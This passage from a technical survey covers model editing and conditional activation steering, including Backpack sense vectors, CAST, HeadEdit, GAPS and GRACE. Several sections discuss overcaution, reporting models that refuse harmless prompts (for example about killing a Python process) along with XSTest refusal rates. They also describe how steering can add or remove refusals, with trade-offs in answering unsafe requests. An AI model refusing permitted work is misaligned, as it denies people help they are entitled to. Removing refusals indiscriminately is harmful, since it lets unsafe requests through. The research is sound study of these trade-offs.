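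Hewitt and colleagues call the edit a qualitative proof of concept. They give two samples of text about the MacBook, one of which continues "but HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". They also give one sample from a similar edit that moves the American football player Tom Brady from the Patriots to the Colts. They didn't measure how often the edit works or what else it changes. The edit changes only what the word "MacBook" contributes, so other words in a prompt, such as "iPhone", still make "Apple" more likely, and a prompt about HP's laptops is no more likely to lead to "MacBook" than before.

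### Learning a change from one sentence

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such edits carry over to more complex text. The editor supplies one plain sentence for each change, called a canonical example, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". For capitals, the test text consists of paragraphs of about 110 tokens that discuss the country and lead up to the name of its capital.

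To limit side effects, they accept an edited model only if its loss on ordinary web text is at most $1 + \epsilon$ times the original's, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001. The Backpack's loss is about 3.0 nats, so the strictest bound allows an increase of about 0.00003 nats. Training also penalizes KL divergence from the original model on general text.

Their method, sense fine-tuning, trains about ten sense vectors for each example and freezes almost everything else. It chooses them with the score

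$$\text{importance}(c) = \sum_{t} \alpha_{tc} \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary text}}\Big[\sum_t \alpha_{tc}\Big]$$

The first sum is the weight on sense vector $c$ when the model predicts the tokens of the answer, and the second is the average weight on that vector in general text. With $\lambda$ at its usual 1,000, a vector with a weight of 0.5 on the example and 0.0001 elsewhere scores 0.4, while one with weights of 0.9 and 0.002 scores −1.1. The score rules out the vectors of common words like "the" and "is", and favours those of the country's name.

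Gradient descent then moves each chosen vector in the direction

$$\alpha_{tc}\Big(u_y - \sum_w P(w)\,u_w\Big)$$

which points towards the row of the correct token $y$ and away from the average row of the tokens the model currently predicts. The new write direction is therefore much like the one in the emoticon edit, but training finds it and sets its strength.

### What the improvements measure

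Each task has its own threshold for success because natural text rarely has only one reasonable continuation. The table shows the share of test cases that passed before training and the change in percentage points after training, at the strictest bound.

| Task | A test case passes if | Before | Sense fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | the capital gets at least 20% | 9.9% | +2.6 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
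| Company heads | the name gets at least 5% | 3.1% | +1.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Stereotypes | the stereotype gets under 0.1% | 76.3% | +1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pronouns for jobs | "he" and "she" are within a factor of 1.5 | 9.2% | +12.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Rare verb forms | the right form is 16 times as likely | 56.4% | +10.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New people and events | a related name gets at least 5% | 23.0% | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
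| Average | | 29.6% | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

Sense fine-tuning gains an average of 4.8 points, against 0.3 for the next best method. Most of that gain comes from pronouns and verb forms. On capitals, sense fine-tuning beats full fine-tuning by only 0.6 points, and the edited model still fails on more than 87% of the passages. With the loosest bound, the average gains are closer, at 8.6 points for sense fine-tuning and 5.7 for full fine-tuning.

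The table also leaves out MEMIT, which the paper tested only on ordinary transformers. On a model with 6.9 billion parameters and the middle bound, MEMIT raised success on capitals by 2.7 points when given only the plain sentences, and by 21.0 points when the editor also marked which words named the country. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table's because the models and bounds differ, but an editor with a list of facts can usually mark the names.

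A bound on average loss still allows large errors on a few tokens. An edited model could make one correct token in every 100,000 about 20 times less likely and still meet the strictest bound. Hewitt and colleagues therefore also tested "hard negatives", passages where an edit is likely to change predictions it shouldn't. After an edit about Japan's capital, for example, the model should still be able to name Kyoto in a passage about the city's temples.

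On these passages, sense fine-tuning did more damage than the other methods at the two looser bounds. At the loosest, it raised the loss on the correct continuation by an average of 2.2 nats, while LoRA raised it by 0.3 and full fine-tuning lowered it slightly. The worst case was stereotypes, where the correct continuation of a hard negative is a definition of the group. The loss on a whole definition rose by 7.2 nats, making the definition over 1,000 times less likely. At the strictest bound, the average damage was close to zero.

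The results for capitals are more encouraging. The hard negatives here are other facts about the same country, the kind ROME damaged most, yet even at the loosest bound the loss on the other city rose by only 0.2 nats. For pronouns, the loss on hard negatives didn't rise at all. The model learned to balance "he" and "she" after "The nurse said", but could still repeat "she" when the text had already used it.

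### Lending the changes to a larger model

GPT-J has no sense vectors, so Hewitt and colleagues ran it alongside the much smaller Backpack and added the Backpack's changes to its predictions:

$$\log P_{\text{new}}(w) = \log P_{\text{GPT-J}}(w) + \beta\,\big[\log P_{\text{edited}}(w) - \log P_{\text{original}}(w)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The first term in the bracket comes from the Backpack after training and the second from the Backpack before training, and $\beta$ is set as close to 1 as the loss bound allows. Training doesn't change the weights $\alpha$, so the bracket equals $\sum \alpha_{\ell ij}\,(u_w \cdot \Delta c_\ell(x_j))$ up to a constant, where $\Delta c_\ell$ is the change in a sense vector. This adds a bias to each of GPT-J's logits, as OpenAI's "logit_bias" setting does, but the size of the bias depends on the context. Both versions of the Backpack use the same weights, which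 can be computed once, so running both takes little more compute than running one.

At the strictest bound, this raised GPT-J's average success by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for a LoRA on GPT-J itself and nothing for full fine-tuning. The order reverses when the bound is looser:

| Allowed increase in loss | Backpack's changes | LoRA on GPT-J | Full fine-tuning of GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +4.1 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
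| 0.01% | +5.6 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| 0.1% | +8.3 | +10.8 | +11.5 |

For company heads at the middle bound, LoRA gained 16.6 points, while the Backpack's changes gained only 1.0. Borrowing the changes makes most sense when almost no side effects are acceptable.

### Where one vector serves several uses

According to Hewitt and colleagues (2023), sense vectors capture "predictive utility", meaning what a word is useful for predicting, rather than dictionary meanings. The vectors for "science" that promote "fiction" and "settled", for example, reflect common phrases, not two meanings of the word. To edit "bank" only in its financial sense, someone would first have to find the vectors that promote words like "loan", then check how much weight those vectors get in sentences about rivers. If one vector promotes both "loan" and "river", a projection can replace "loan" and leave "river" unchanged, but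 the vector will then promote the replacement word in sentences about rivers too.

An edit to a sense vector affects every context that gives the vector weight. To teach the Backpack that the capital of Nauru is Yaren, sense fine-tuning changed vectors of "aur", one of the tokens in "Nauru". Those vectors now promote the tokens of "Yaren" wherever they have weight, including in questions about Nauru's other towns and in any other word that contains the token "aur". The edit has less effect in those contexts only if the model gives the vectors less weight, which the editor can't control.

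### Backpacks in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly used Backpacks for purposes other than editing facts or word meanings. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (Afzali, Velae and colleagues, 2025) turned the same 170-million-parameter model into a ranker for search results. Halving the contribution of the two sense-vector numbers that best separate pairs such as "he" and "she" reduced a measure of gender imbalance in the top ten results from 0.064 to 0.053, but also reduced a standard score for ranking quality from 0.334 to 0.325. This edit applies to every word in every search, so it is much less targeted than the MacBook edit. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (Cruz, Adelani and Aji, 2026) adapted an English Backpack to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish by aligning its sense vectors across translated sentences. *iBERT* (2025) applies a similar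 design, with eight sense vectors per token, to a model that represents text instead of generating it.

The main obstacle to wider use is that developers have to choose the architecture before training. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) tried to convert SmolLM2, an ordinary model with 360 million parameters, into a Backpack. Its perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357, depending on the conversion method. They think the weighted sum of sense vectors can't carry all the information in the model's final activations.

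Their alternative, ACROS, leaves the trained model frozen and adds the sense vectors beside it:

$$h' = h + g \sum_{j,\,\ell} \alpha_{\ell i j}\; c_\ell(x_j)$$

Here $h$ is the original model's final activation and $g$ is a trained number that starts at zero. Perplexity stayed at 25.09, and the method also worked on two other families of small models. But most of the prediction still comes from $h$, which the sense vectors don't control. The model might still predict "Apple" after an editor deletes the association with Apple from every sense vector of "MacBook".

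Cruz and Aji strengthened one sense vector by 20% in 5,161 sentences to try to make suitable substitutes for a word more likely. When they chose the vector by looking at the right answers, the substitutes always became more likely, but only by a factor of about 1.0016 on average. When they chose it from the model's own top predictions, the edit helped in 89.8% of cases, compared with about half for a random vector.

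Cruz and Aji also changed single coordinates of the ordinary final activation. These edits pushed about 6.2 times harder than the sense edits did, but caused about 31 times the KL divergence. They take this as evidence that sense vectors are more precise. But for small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the push, so making a sense edit 6.2 times stronger would cause about 39 times its original divergence. So at equal success, the sense edits were probably no more precise than the ordinary ones. Cruz and Aji say that their results don't amount to an editing system ready for use.

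An editor who controls the prompts can avoid the problem of shared vectors by adding a new word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes a method that freezes a model, adds one token to its vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding. The model's output is unchanged when the new word is absent, so the person writing the prompt decides where the change applies. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), a new word for short answers cut the average response from 787 words to 90.

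## Steering a model only where a condition holds

Activation steering leaves a model's weights alone and adds a vector to its hidden activations while it runs. To find the vector, an editor usually collects activations from examples of the behaviour they want and the behaviour they don't, then subtracts one average from the other. The edited activation is

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. Every token gets the same addition, so a constant vector has much the same fault as a remapping. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a vector for refusal to a small Qwen model, which then declined to name two countries that use the euro. Experiments in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) had the same result more broadly. Adding a refusal direction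 generally made models refuse more of the prompts they had been accepting, and the effect was strongest in Llama models.

The remedy is to multiply the vector by a condition computed from the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\, v, \qquad 0 \le g(h) \le 1$$

The condition for steering can be any function of $h$, including one with a sharp threshold, whereas in a rank-one edit to the weights it has to be a dot product with the read direction.

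### The word "kill"

A model may refuse to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" because "kill" also occurs in harmful requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. In one of the unsafe prompts, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Llama 2 70B, with the system prompt that Meta first recommended, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Of the safe prompts that use a word with a second, unsafe meaning, it fully refused 28% and partly refused 24%.

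Röttger and colleagues blame these refusals on "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models react to certain words regardless of context. They found that giving Mistral 7B a system prompt that emphasised safety didn't solve the problem. Full refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 23.5% to 87.5%, but full refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 0.8% to 9.6%. Training can teach a model to tell harmful uses of a word from harmless ones. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), a model trained to check its draft answers for safety explained how to end the Python process.

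An editor can't tell a request to kill a Python process from a request to kill a person at the word "kill", because the model hasn't yet read "Python process" or "person", so the condition has to use a later token or the whole prompt. It also has to depend on whether the request is harmful rather than on whether it contains "kill". Suppose the activation $h$ at the end of a prompt has two numbers, the first for whether the prompt contains "kill" and the second for whether the request is harmful. An editor could compute a condition direction $c$ by subtracting the average activation of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones, and steer towards refusal whenever $c \cdot h$ is positive.

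| Prompt (invented figures) | Activation | $c \cdot h$, ordinary harmless examples | $c \cdot h$, harmless examples with "kill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a person?" | (3, 2) | 17 | 8 |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | (3, −2) | 1 | −8 |
| "Name two countries that use the euro" | (0, −2) | −8 | −8 |

If the harmless examples are like the euro question, $c$ is $(3, 4)$, and the edit makes the model wrongly refuse the Python question. If they also contain "kill", the word cancels out, $c$ becomes $(0, 4)$, and all three prompts fall on the correct side of the threshold. A higher threshold would also have fixed the first version, but the editor would have needed to test a prompt like the Python one to know to raise it.

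### A threshold on a direction

Lee and colleagues call their method conditional activation steering, or CAST. It uses one vector $v$ for the behaviour and another, $c$, for the condition:

$$g(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{proj}_c h = \frac{c \cdot h}{c \cdot c}\, c$$

Here "sim" is cosine similarity. A search over the training examples determines the layer, the threshold $\theta$ and whether steering applies above or below it. The refusal vector came from combining 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical refusal openings and 100 compliant ones. The condition vector came from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, each paired with a random harmless instruction.

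They tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they hadn't used for training. The constant refusal vector raised refusals on both kinds of prompt, while CAST raised them mainly on the harmful ones:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

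The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, so the test gives little evidence about harmless uses of words like "kill". The harmless training examples also came from Alpaca, which corresponds to the weaker of the two choices in the invented example.

An editor can join several conditions with "or", so that the model refuses both hate speech and legal questions, for example. The editor can also reverse the comparison, so that the model refuses everything except one topic. This worked better when the permitted topic was hate speech than when it was legal opinions, because hate speech is less like the other topics in the test.

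Other researchers have had less success with CAST's condition. In *AlphaSteer* (2025), models with CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems, because most of the problems fell on the "harmful" side of the threshold and the models refused them. The formula suggests a reason. Reversing $h$ also reverses its projection, so the similarity is just the absolute value of the cosine between $h$ and $c$. It measures how much of the condition direction is present but not which way it points. In Hermes 2 Pro, the search chose to steer when the similarity was below 0.048, so the trigger was a near-absence of the condition direction. With a trigger like that, a prompt unlike any of the training examples could easily count as harmful. (In practice CAST also applies a nonlinear function to the projection, which doesn't obviously change this.)

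CAST can also fail to act. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic text in three small models. The best conditions the search found had F1 scores of only 70% to 73%, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The condition often failed to trigger, especially in Gemma 2 2B, so toxicity fell little.

A more accurate detector makes steering more selective, but the editor could also use it without steering, by returning a fixed refusal whenever it flags a prompt. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares this method with steering towards refusal, using the same detector for both. On the safe XSTest prompts, the detector flagged almost nothing, and both methods refused 2.0%, the same as the original model. On a harder set of harmless prompts, the original model refused 32.5% and the detector wrongly flagged 21%. Refusals rose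 to 46.3% with steering and 47.5% with the fixed reply, while harmful requests succeeded equally often under both. For outright refusal, steering had no real advantage over the simpler method. It is more useful when the editor wants to change the content or style of an answer, which a fixed reply can't do.

### Reducing mistaken refusals

CAST adds refusals, but the Python question needs one removed. Lee and colleagues also subtracted the refusal vector when a condition held, which made a model answer categories of prompts it had refused. They didn't try this on harmless uses of ambiguous words.

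HeadEdit corrects logits using a few directions in the final activation. He et al. tested it on harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for mistaken refusals, and unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. The edit acts at the end of the prompt or early in the answer. It has no threshold, because the size of the correction depends on how much of HeadEdit's directions the activation already contains.

The table compares HeadEdit with two other methods. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds a constant vector, and Spherical Steering rotates the activation towards the desired direction when a gate allows it. The figures marked "about" follow from the paper's overall accuracy scores, which imply that the test had three harmless requests for each unsafe one.

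| Model | Method | Harmless requests answered | Unsafe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 57.3% | 29.5% |
| | CAA | 70.2% | about 32% |
| | Spherical Steering | 67.0% | about 18% |
| | HeadEdit | 72.2% | about 30% |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 63.4% | 27.3% |
| | CAA | 61.1% | about 25% |
| | Spherical Steering | 69.9% | about 27% |
| | HeadEdit | 69.5% | about 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 90.8% | 31.8% |
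| | CAA | 99.3% | about 57% |
| | Spherical Steering | 95.0% | about 41% |
| | HeadEdit | 93.1% | about 32% |

HeadEdit reduced mistaken refusals in all three models without making them noticeably more likely to answer unsafe requests. The constant vector nearly eliminated mistaken refusals in Llama, but Llama then also answered most unsafe requests. On Qwen, Spherical Steering arguably did better than HeadEdit, since it reduced both mistaken refusals and answers to unsafe requests. HeadEdit has the higher accuracy on Qwen partly because three quarters of the test requests are harmless.

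Fine-tuning didn't avoid the trade-off either. He and colleagues trained a LoRA on the same pairs of responses, and the tuned Llama answered 99.5% of harmless requests but also 58.5% of unsafe ones. With HeadEdit, Qwen still failed to answer more than a quarter of the harmless requests. These results cover mistaken refusals of every kind, so they don't show how many of the corrected refusals were due to an ambiguous word.

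### Choosing which dimensions to steer

CAST's condition switches the whole vector on or off. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, published in September, add a separate condition for each dimension of the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication dimension by dimension, and each entry of the two masks is 0 or 1.

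The first mask, $m^{\text{sep}}$, keeps the dimensions that separate the unwanted concept from the wanted one. For each dimension, the editor estimates the probability that a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one. A probability of 0.5 means the dimension carries no information. With 700 examples of each kind, the mask keeps a dimension only if this probability is below about 0.39 or above 0.61. The mask stays the same in every context.

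The second mask, $m^{\text{post}}$, depends on the current activation. It models a dimension's values for each concept as a normal distribution and steers the dimension only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted concept. For example, if a dimension averages 3 in toxic text and 1 in other text, with a spread of 1 in both, the mask steers it whenever its value is above 2. Fereidouni and colleagues use a similar calculation for their graded suppression of sparse autoencoder features.

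GAPS was tested on Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 1.7B, both with CAST and with DSAS, the method from *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*. DSAS replaces CAST's switch with a trained classifier's output, so the steering can be partial. The two tasks were to reduce toxic continuations and to remove a concept such as "cloud" or "church" from the model's writing. Each method used the strength that worked best among those that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered a general-knowledge score by at most 3%.

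| Method | Toxic text, Gemma | Toxic text, Qwen | Concept remaining, Gemma | Concept remaining, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% | 100% | 100% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% | 64.7% | 66.8% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% | 68.0% | 66.4% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% | 53.1% | 59.2% |

GAPS helped in all eight comparisons, though only modestly when removing concepts from Qwen. Most of the gain came from the second mask. Used alone, it did better than the first mask in seven of the eight comparisons, apparently because knowing whether a dimension expresses the concept now is more useful than knowing whether it ever does. With CAST, using only the first mask made concept removal from Gemma slightly worse.

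The limits on perplexity and knowledge are only upper limits, so methods that meet them can still have different side effects. The most striking result, 0.48% toxic text on Gemma, came with a perplexity of 16.5, compared with 15.8 for DSAS alone. The concept test contrasted each concept with the other six, not with other meanings of the same word, so it doesn't show whether an edit against clouds in the sky would also affect text about cloud computing.

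The second mask also assumes that the unwanted concept is as common as the wanted one. In the example with averages of 3 and 1, about 16% of values from ordinary text are above 2, so the mask would often steer that dimension by mistake. If only one text in 100 were toxic, adjusting for this would raise the cut-off from 2 to about 4.3. The mask would then almost never steer ordinary text in that dimension, but it would miss about 90% of toxic cases there. The full method depends less on any one cut-off because it combines many dimensions and a separate condition $g(h)$.

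### Choosing which tokens to steer

Methods that steer more tokens tend to have larger effects, which makes it hard to tell whether one condition is better than another. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, November 2026) removes this difference by fixing the share of tokens that each method may steer. It also keeps the vector, layer and strength the same, so the methods differ only in which tokens they select.

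Their simpler method, contrastive feature projection (CFP), steers the tokens whose activations point least in the desired direction. The other, called CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. If $e_t$ is how far token $t$ falls short of a target level, CLABS keeps a running average and steers with probability $p_t$:

$$\bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t$$

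with $p_t$ limited to between 0 and 1. The constants $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$ set the weight on the present token and on the average, and $p_0$ is adjusted to give the intended share of steered tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, a single token with a shortfall of 2 raises the average from 0 to 0.2, while ten in a row with a shortfall of 1 raise it to about 0.65. A lasting drift therefore attracts more steering than a brief one.

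The experiments steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to make their text less toxic, more fearful or sadder. The baselines chose which tokens to steer at random, by the model's uncertainty about the next token, or by how accurately a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the activation. At the smallest share of steered tokens, CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour two to three times as much as choosing tokens at random or by uncertainty did. Steering about half the tokens with CLABS had 89% to 92% of the effect on emotion that steering every token had.

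The side effects also depended on the selection. The table shows results for ordinary instructions given to Gemma while it was being steered away from toxicity. The last column shows how often GPT-5 mini chose the steered answer over the unsteered one.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Steered answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% |
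| Half, where the model is most uncertain | 28.1 | 54.0% |
| Half, by CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| Half, by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% |

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters, but steering a fixed share of tokens is the wrong rule for a selective edit. Most ordinary instructions need no steering away from toxicity, yet these methods still steered about half the tokens. When the aim is to add fear, CFP steers the least fearful tokens, so it acts most on neutral text. Someone who wants to change a model's behavior only in some contexts would need a condition like CAST's to determine whether to steer, and could then use CFP or CLABS to choose the tokens.

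### A radius around stored activations

A threshold on a direction divides all possible activations into two halves, so even an unfamiliar prompt has to fall on one side. GRACE, an older method, acts only near examples it has stored. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, designed it for correcting a model's mistakes one at a time. Each correction stores three things: a key $k_i$, which is the activation entering a chosen layer; a value $v_i$, trained to produce the right answer; and a radius $\epsilon_i$. If $k_i$ is the nearest key to the current activation $h$, the layer's output becomes

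$$h_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \|h - k_i\| < \epsilon_i \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the original layer. In models that generate text, GRACE makes this replacement at the last token of the prompt, where the activation can already reflect all of "kill a Python process".

Suppose an editor stores a helpful answer to the Python question. A reworded version is 2 away from the key, and "How do I kill a person?" is 2.5 away. A radius of 0.5 limits the edit to the original wording, while a radius of 3 covers both the rewording and the harmful request. Any radius between 2 and 2.5 would work, but the editor may not know these distances in advance, and no radius works if the harmful request is closer to the key than the rewording is.

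GRACE adjusts the radii as it receives more corrections. If the initial radius is 1.5, the reworded question falls outside it. If the model gets that question wrong, GRACE adds 1.5 to the key's radius, because both questions have the same answer. The new radius of 3 includes the harmful request. If someone later corrects that request too, GRACE gives it its own key and sets both radii to half the distance between them, 1.25. The first key's radius then no longer includes the harmful request, but it also excludes the reworded question again.

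Hartvigsen and colleagues found the same trade-off when they made 3,000 corrections to T5, a model with 60 million parameters. An initial radius of 0.1 preserved the original performance best, but most corrections needed their own key, and they generalised less well to unseen rewordings. With a radius of 3.0, the corrections generalised better and needed fewer keys, but they interfered more with other questions. Corrections made in the middle layers generalised best.

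In the main tests of GRACE, 1,000 corrections to T5 needed 137 keys. The model scored 0.96 on the corrected questions and 0.69 on its original task, down from 0.72. Fine-tuning on each mistake instead gave 0.82 and 0.56. Another test made 1,392 corrections to GPT-2 XL, replacing inaccurate sentences in biographies written by GPT-3 with sentences from Wikipedia. Perplexity on ordinary web text was 15.8 afterwards, down from 16.0, while the same series of edits with ROME raised it to 30.3. But GRACE needed 1,341 keys for these corrections, nearly one per correction, so it was little more than a lookup table for this task.

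### Running costs and later layers

An editor can add a constant vector to a layer's bias, and the edited model then runs like any other. A thresholded condition needs an extra component that runs with the model, so anyone who copies only the weights gets the unedited version. The extra calculation is usually small. CFP needs one dot product per token, and GAPS needs a few operations per dimension. But GRACE has to search its stored keys, which made T5 1.32 times slower when there were about 4,500.

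According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), CAST saves time by checking its condition only while the model processes the prompt. The result then applies to the whole answer. A false alarm can therefore spoil every sentence, and a harmless-looking prompt can lead to a harmful answer without triggering the condition.

An edit can do harm even when its condition is correct, because later layers can respond to the added vector, as they did in the emoticon edit. Steering every token, for example, raised Gemma's perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2. HeadEdit avoids later layers' responses by acting after the last layer, though its changes to the first words of an answer still affect what the model writes next. He and colleagues found no systematic loss in mathematics and science, but on Qwen3-4B the edit against agreeing with users' false claims lowered the mathematics score by 5.2% and raised the science score by 3.8%.

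Another approach is to take the later layers into account when choosing the edit. Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, published in November, change one activation at one layer and position. They first run the rest of the model with the text before that position hidden, so that earlier words can affect the prediction only through the chosen activation. They then calculate how the log-odds $S$ of a chosen word depend on that activation. If $\nabla S$ is the gradient and $S^*$ the desired log-odds, the edit is approximately

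$$h' = h + \frac{S^* - S(h)}{\|\nabla S\|^2}\,\nabla S$$

This is the smallest change that would reach $S^*$ if the later layers were linear. Raising a word's probability from 1% to 99% means raising its log-odds by about 9.2. If the gradient has length 2, the activation has to move by about 4.6. Because the layers aren't linear, Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure the actual effect by putting the new activation back into the ordinary model, with the full text visible.

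They replaced one concept with another in five language models and scored each edit by how far probability moved from the old word to the new one. Averaged over four tasks and all layers, the score on Qwen3.5-9B was 19.2, compared with 7.1 for the best alternative, which used a linear approximation of the later layers. On Gemma 3 12B, the scores were 6.1 and 3.3. The score depends only on those two words, so an edit could score well even if it disrupted the rest of the prediction.

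iLens has no condition of its own, since the person making the edit chooses the prompt, layer and position. Someone could use it to change how a model interprets "kill" in one question about Python, but would need to calculate a new edit for the next question. To apply such edits automatically, they would also need a detector that recognises which questions need one.
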